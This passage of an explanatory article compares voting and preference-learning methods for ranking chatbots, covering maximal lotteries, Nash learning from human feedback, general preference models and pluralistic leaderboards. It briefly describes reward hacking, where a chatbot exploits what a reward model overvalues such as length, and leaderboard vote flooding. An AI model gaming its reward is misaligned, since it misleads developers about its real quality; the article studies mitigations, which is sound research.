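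They also compare voting methods by whether adding copies of a model can change the winner. It can under Copeland, but not under Ranked Pairs or maximal lotteries. In the four-model example, adding an exact copy of B would give A an extra win and C an extra loss, so A would win alone. Another criterion is that a method that chooses A for each of two separate groups of voters should also choose A for the groups combined. No method that always names a definite winner can meet this criterion and also always choose the Condorcet winner when there is one. Maximal lotteries do both, which is a large part of why Lanctot and colleagues recommend them.

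Fleisig and colleagues propose a smaller change that keeps Bradley–Terry. They first rank the models by how many others each one beats, then give more weight to wins by models near the top. With this change, the most places gained by adding copies fell from 15 to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81.

Changing the ranking method would not stop another attack, in which someone floods the site with prompts that suit one model. Adding up to 10,000 votes on prompts in a favourable language raised models by as many as 15 places, with one moving from 33rd to 18th on Hungarian prompts. The extra votes can change the majorities themselves, so they would also distort the results of Copeland, Ranked Pairs and maximal lotteries.

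There is little evidence on which method best predicts new results, and it comes from settings other than human votes on chatbot answers. Lanctot and colleagues ranked human players of the board game Diplomacy using about 28,000 games, then tested each ranking on 3,000 others. Copeland had the lowest error, significantly below Elo's. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) reports a contest between AI agents in which changing the method mostly changed the order in the middle of the table. However, one variant, which treated each match as a separate election, produced a different winner from Ranked Pairs.

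### A separate winner for each kind of prompt

Maximal lotteries can also favour models that do very badly on particular tasks or with particular groups of people, even when there is no cycle, as Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*. Suppose 60% of votes are about coding and 40% about writing, and A beats B 90% of the time on coding but only 5% of the time on writing. A's overall win rate is 56%, so with only these two models the lottery always picks A, although B wins 95% of the votes about writing. Khalaf and colleagues instead choose a lottery that still does well if the mix of votes shifts within plausible limits.

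Alternatively, a leaderboard could stop pooling the prompts. *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) computes a separate lottery over models for each context, such as a prompt, a topic or a group of users. Every model with a positive probability counts as a winner in that context. If a cycle comes from mixing coding, writing and mathematics prompts, this method would find one winner on each topic instead of three joint winners.

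Splitting votes by context leaves fewer votes in each context, and often none on some pairs. Ma and colleagues estimate the missing win rates with a statistical model and add a correction that limits the effect of errors in that model.

They also add a penalty for concentrating probability on a few models. With the penalty, a small change in win rates can change the lottery only by a proportionally small amount, which would prevent the sudden fall from 59% to nothing in the example. A heavier penalty makes the result steadier, but it also gives some probability to models that would otherwise get none.

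### Nash learning from human feedback

Rémi Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied the same idea to training. Their method, Nash learning from human feedback, does without a reward model and works like this:

1. Train a preference model that takes a prompt and two answers and estimates the chance that a person prefers one to the other.
2. Have two chatbots answer the same prompts, each trying to produce the answer that the preference model favours.
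3. Continue until neither can improve its win rate by changing how it answers.

Writing $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for the two chatbots' probabilities of giving each answer, the goal is

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

where $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the chance that a person prefers an answer from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, and it is the same thing as a maximal lottery over all the answers the chatbot could give. In practice, developers also penalise the chatbot for drifting too far from the model they started with.

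In their March 2025 paper, Liu and colleagues prove that under this method, the chatbot settles on a single answer to a prompt if and only if that answer is a Condorcet winner. Otherwise it randomly chooses among at least three answers. The proof assumes that no two answers tie exactly and that the penalty for drifting is close to zero.

If a chatbot always gives an answer that isn't a Condorcet winner, some other answer beats it, and an opponent that always gives that other answer wins more than half the time. A chatbot that mixes only two answers also loses more than half the time to an opponent that always gives whichever of the two beats the other. If there is a Condorcet winner, a chatbot that always gives it wins more than half the time against any opponent that ever gives a different answer.

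The Nash solution mixes several answers only when there is a cycle at the top, so that no single answer beats all the others. Liu and colleagues give an example with four answers in which the first three form a cycle and the fourth beats them by majorities of 53%, 52% and 51%. In this example, the Nash solution always gives the fourth answer.

Liu and colleagues describe this mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences, because a fully optimised reward model would push the chatbot towards one answer regardless of the majorities. Mixtures should be common, because a Condorcet winner is unlikely when a few labelers rank many answers. But in their setting, there is often no winner only because the panel is small, as in the earlier case of 100 answers where an average of 2.3 rivals beat the best one by luck. When any rival beats the best answer, Nash learning on that panel's majorities must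 give some probability to at least one worse answer. With a large enough panel, it would always give the best one, so some of the variety is sampling error.

Nor does the method protect minorities in general. If 51% of people prefer one answer to every alternative, the other 49% get nothing.

When the Nash solution mixes several answers, their probabilities needn't match the shares of people who like each one best. In the earlier example of short, medium and long answers, only 4% of voters liked the medium answer best. But the three majorities in the cycle were all 52%, so the Nash solution gives each answer a third of the probability. That may be a reasonable compromise, since most voters ranked the medium answer second.

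### How two numbers per answer can encode a cycle

Nash learning needs a preference model that can represent cycles. One option is a network that reads both answers together, but comparing 100 answers this way takes 4,950 separate readings. The general preference model by Zhang and colleagues reads each answer once and turns it into a list of numbers. In the simplest version, answer $i$ becomes a point $(a_i, b_i)$, and the log-odds that people prefer $i$ to $j$ are

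$$s(i \succ j) = a_i b_j - b_i a_j$$

Swapping the two answers changes the sign of the score, as it should. A matrix with this property is called *skew-symmetric*.

If all the points lie at distance 1 from the centre, the formula has a simple geometric meaning. Answer $i$ beats answer $j$ when going anticlockwise from $i$ to $j$ takes less than half a turn. Now put three answers at equal distances round the circle:

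- A at (1, 0)
- B at (−0.5, 0.87)
- C at (−0.5, −0.87)

B is a third of a turn from A, C a third of a turn from B, and A a third of a turn from C. Each score is 0.87, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. The model can also multiply the scores by a number that depends on the prompt. Multiplying by 0.8 lowers all three win rates to 67%, as in the three-voter example at the start.

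Bradley–Terry is the special case where every answer has $b = 1$, so the score is $a_i - a_j$, the difference between two rewards. All the points then lie on a straight line above the centre, so they can't surround it and there can be no cycle.

With more numbers per answer, the model adds the scores from several such planes. Zhang and colleagues prove that $2n$ numbers per answer are enough to represent any set of log-odds among $n$ answers. To train a chatbot, they sample several answers to each prompt, compute each answer's average score against the others, and make answers with high averages more likely. In a perfectly balanced cycle, every answer has an average of zero, so training makes none more likely.

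The May 2026 successor by Huang, Li and colleagues addresses a limitation of this design. With only two numbers per answer, no answer can beat all three members of a cycle, because all three would have to lie within half a turn of it in the same direction, and three points that form a cycle never fit into half a turn. For the same reason, D can't lose to all three others in the worked example with A, B, C and D. More numbers help, but Huang, Li and colleagues prove that however many numbers each answer gets, there is some cycle whose members no single answer can all beat.

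Their solution is to add an ordinary reward:

$$s(i \succ j) = (r_i - r_j) + c_{ij}$$

Here $c_{ij}$ is the score from the general preference model. An answer with a high enough reward $r$ beats everything in the cycle, however complicated the cycle is. The chatbot is trained in stages, mostly on the reward at first, with the cyclic part added later.

Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, aim instead to stop a chatbot from *reward hacking*, or getting a high reward by exploiting one thing the reward model overvalues, such as length. They use a general preference model with three planes and put the scores from each plane on the same scale, so that a chatbot gains less from excelling on one plane while getting worse on the others. If the variation in scores starts to concentrate on one plane, the training procedure reduces that plane's weight.

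### What the gains are measured against

The new models often do better than Bradley–Terry on the tests these papers use. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model can pick the better of two answers, Zhang and colleagues' best small model scored 82.3% and Bradley–Terry scored 74.9%. With a larger base model, the scores were 91.9% and 90.6%.

The results for trained chatbots are less clear. The table shows scores on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4-Turbo judged whether a chatbot's answers were better than reference answers that GPT-4-Turbo had also written. All four chatbots started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the preference models were the larger of the two sizes. The length-controlled column adjusts for the judge's tendency to favor long answers.

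| Training method | Preference model | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Bradley–Terry | 38.6% | 40.4% | 1,969 |
| Zhang and colleagues | general | 41.5% | 39.0% | 3,249 |
| Standard online training | Bradley–Terry | 40.5% | 41.9% | 1,893 |
| Umer and colleagues | general | 48.3% | 56.5% | 1,600 |

In Zhang and colleagues' method, the general model raised the plain win rate, but answers became 65% longer and the length-controlled win rate fell. The same happened in all four of their comparisons after the third and last round of training. This suggests that much of the gain came from the judge's preference for longer answers.

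Umer and colleagues' gain of 14.6 points is much larger, and the answers got shorter. But their method changes several things at once, including the separate scaling of each plane and the adjustment for reward hacking, so the table can't show how much the ability to represent cycles contributed. Several ordinary reward models, each scaled separately, might resist reward hacking in a similar way without representing any cycles.

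The best chatbot that Huang, Li and colleagues trained had a length-controlled win rate of 44.75% on AlpacaEval 2.0. Their best result on Arena-Hard, which also uses a language model as the judge, was 46.8%. Both results were higher than those from the same kind of training with Bradley–Terry or the general preference model.

None of these tests uses human judgments known to contain cycles. The cyclic datasets come from AI ratings of UltraFeedback answers, with the criterion changing between comparisons. RewardBench treats one answer in each pair as correct, and language models judge the chatbots' answers. The gains may well be real, but a more flexible model can improve for many reasons. The gains therefore aren't evidence that people's preferences cycle or that representing cycles produces answers people like better.

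### Leaderboards for groups that disagree

A single ranking can fail to reflect many voters' preferences even when no majorities cycle. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes a population in which 60% of people rank six models in the order a, b, c, d, e, f and the other 40% rank them in the opposite order. In every pair, 60% prefer the model that comes earlier in the alphabet, so Bradley–Terry ranks the models from a to f.

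Suppose each person tries the top three models on the leaderboard. The larger group gets its three favourites, but the smaller group gets the three models it likes least. Haghtalab and colleagues construct another population with the same win rate for every pair, in which everyone's favourite is a, b or c, so the top three suit that population very well.

No method that uses only the pooled win rates can tell these populations apart, because pooling discards which votes came from the same people. Copeland and Ranked Pairs would give the order a to f for both, and a maximal lottery would put all its probability on a. Nash learning would do the same if a to f were answers to a prompt.

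Haghtalab and colleagues' remedy uses *local stability*, a condition from the theory of committee elections. A leaderboard's top $k$ models are locally stable if, for every model outside the top $k$, at most a share $1/k$ of people prefer it to all $k$ of them. In the first population, 40% prefer f to each of a, b and c, which is more than a third, so the top three fail. Replacing c with f fixes this, because the top three then include each person's favourite. A good ranking should pass this test for every $k$.

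The team's algorithm builds the list in rounds, and each round picks models for people whom the earlier choices represent poorly. They prove that it comes within a constant factor of local stability. For choosing a single group of $k$ models, the factor is about 16, which means that at most a share $16/k$ of people would prefer an outside model to the whole group. This guarantee is only meaningful for groups of more than 16 models. Haghtalab and colleagues report that the method did much better than this bound in experiments on simulated preferences and on data derived from Arena votes, and that Bradley–Terry rankings could violate local stability.

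Collecting the votes is harder. The algorithm requires each person to make a number of comparisons roughly proportional to $k$, and it assumes that each person ranks the models consistently. In early 2024, the average Arena voter had cast fewer than three votes, each on a prompt of their own. To use the method for a top ten, Arena would probably have to ask each person for dozens of comparisons and check that their preferences between models stay the same across prompts.
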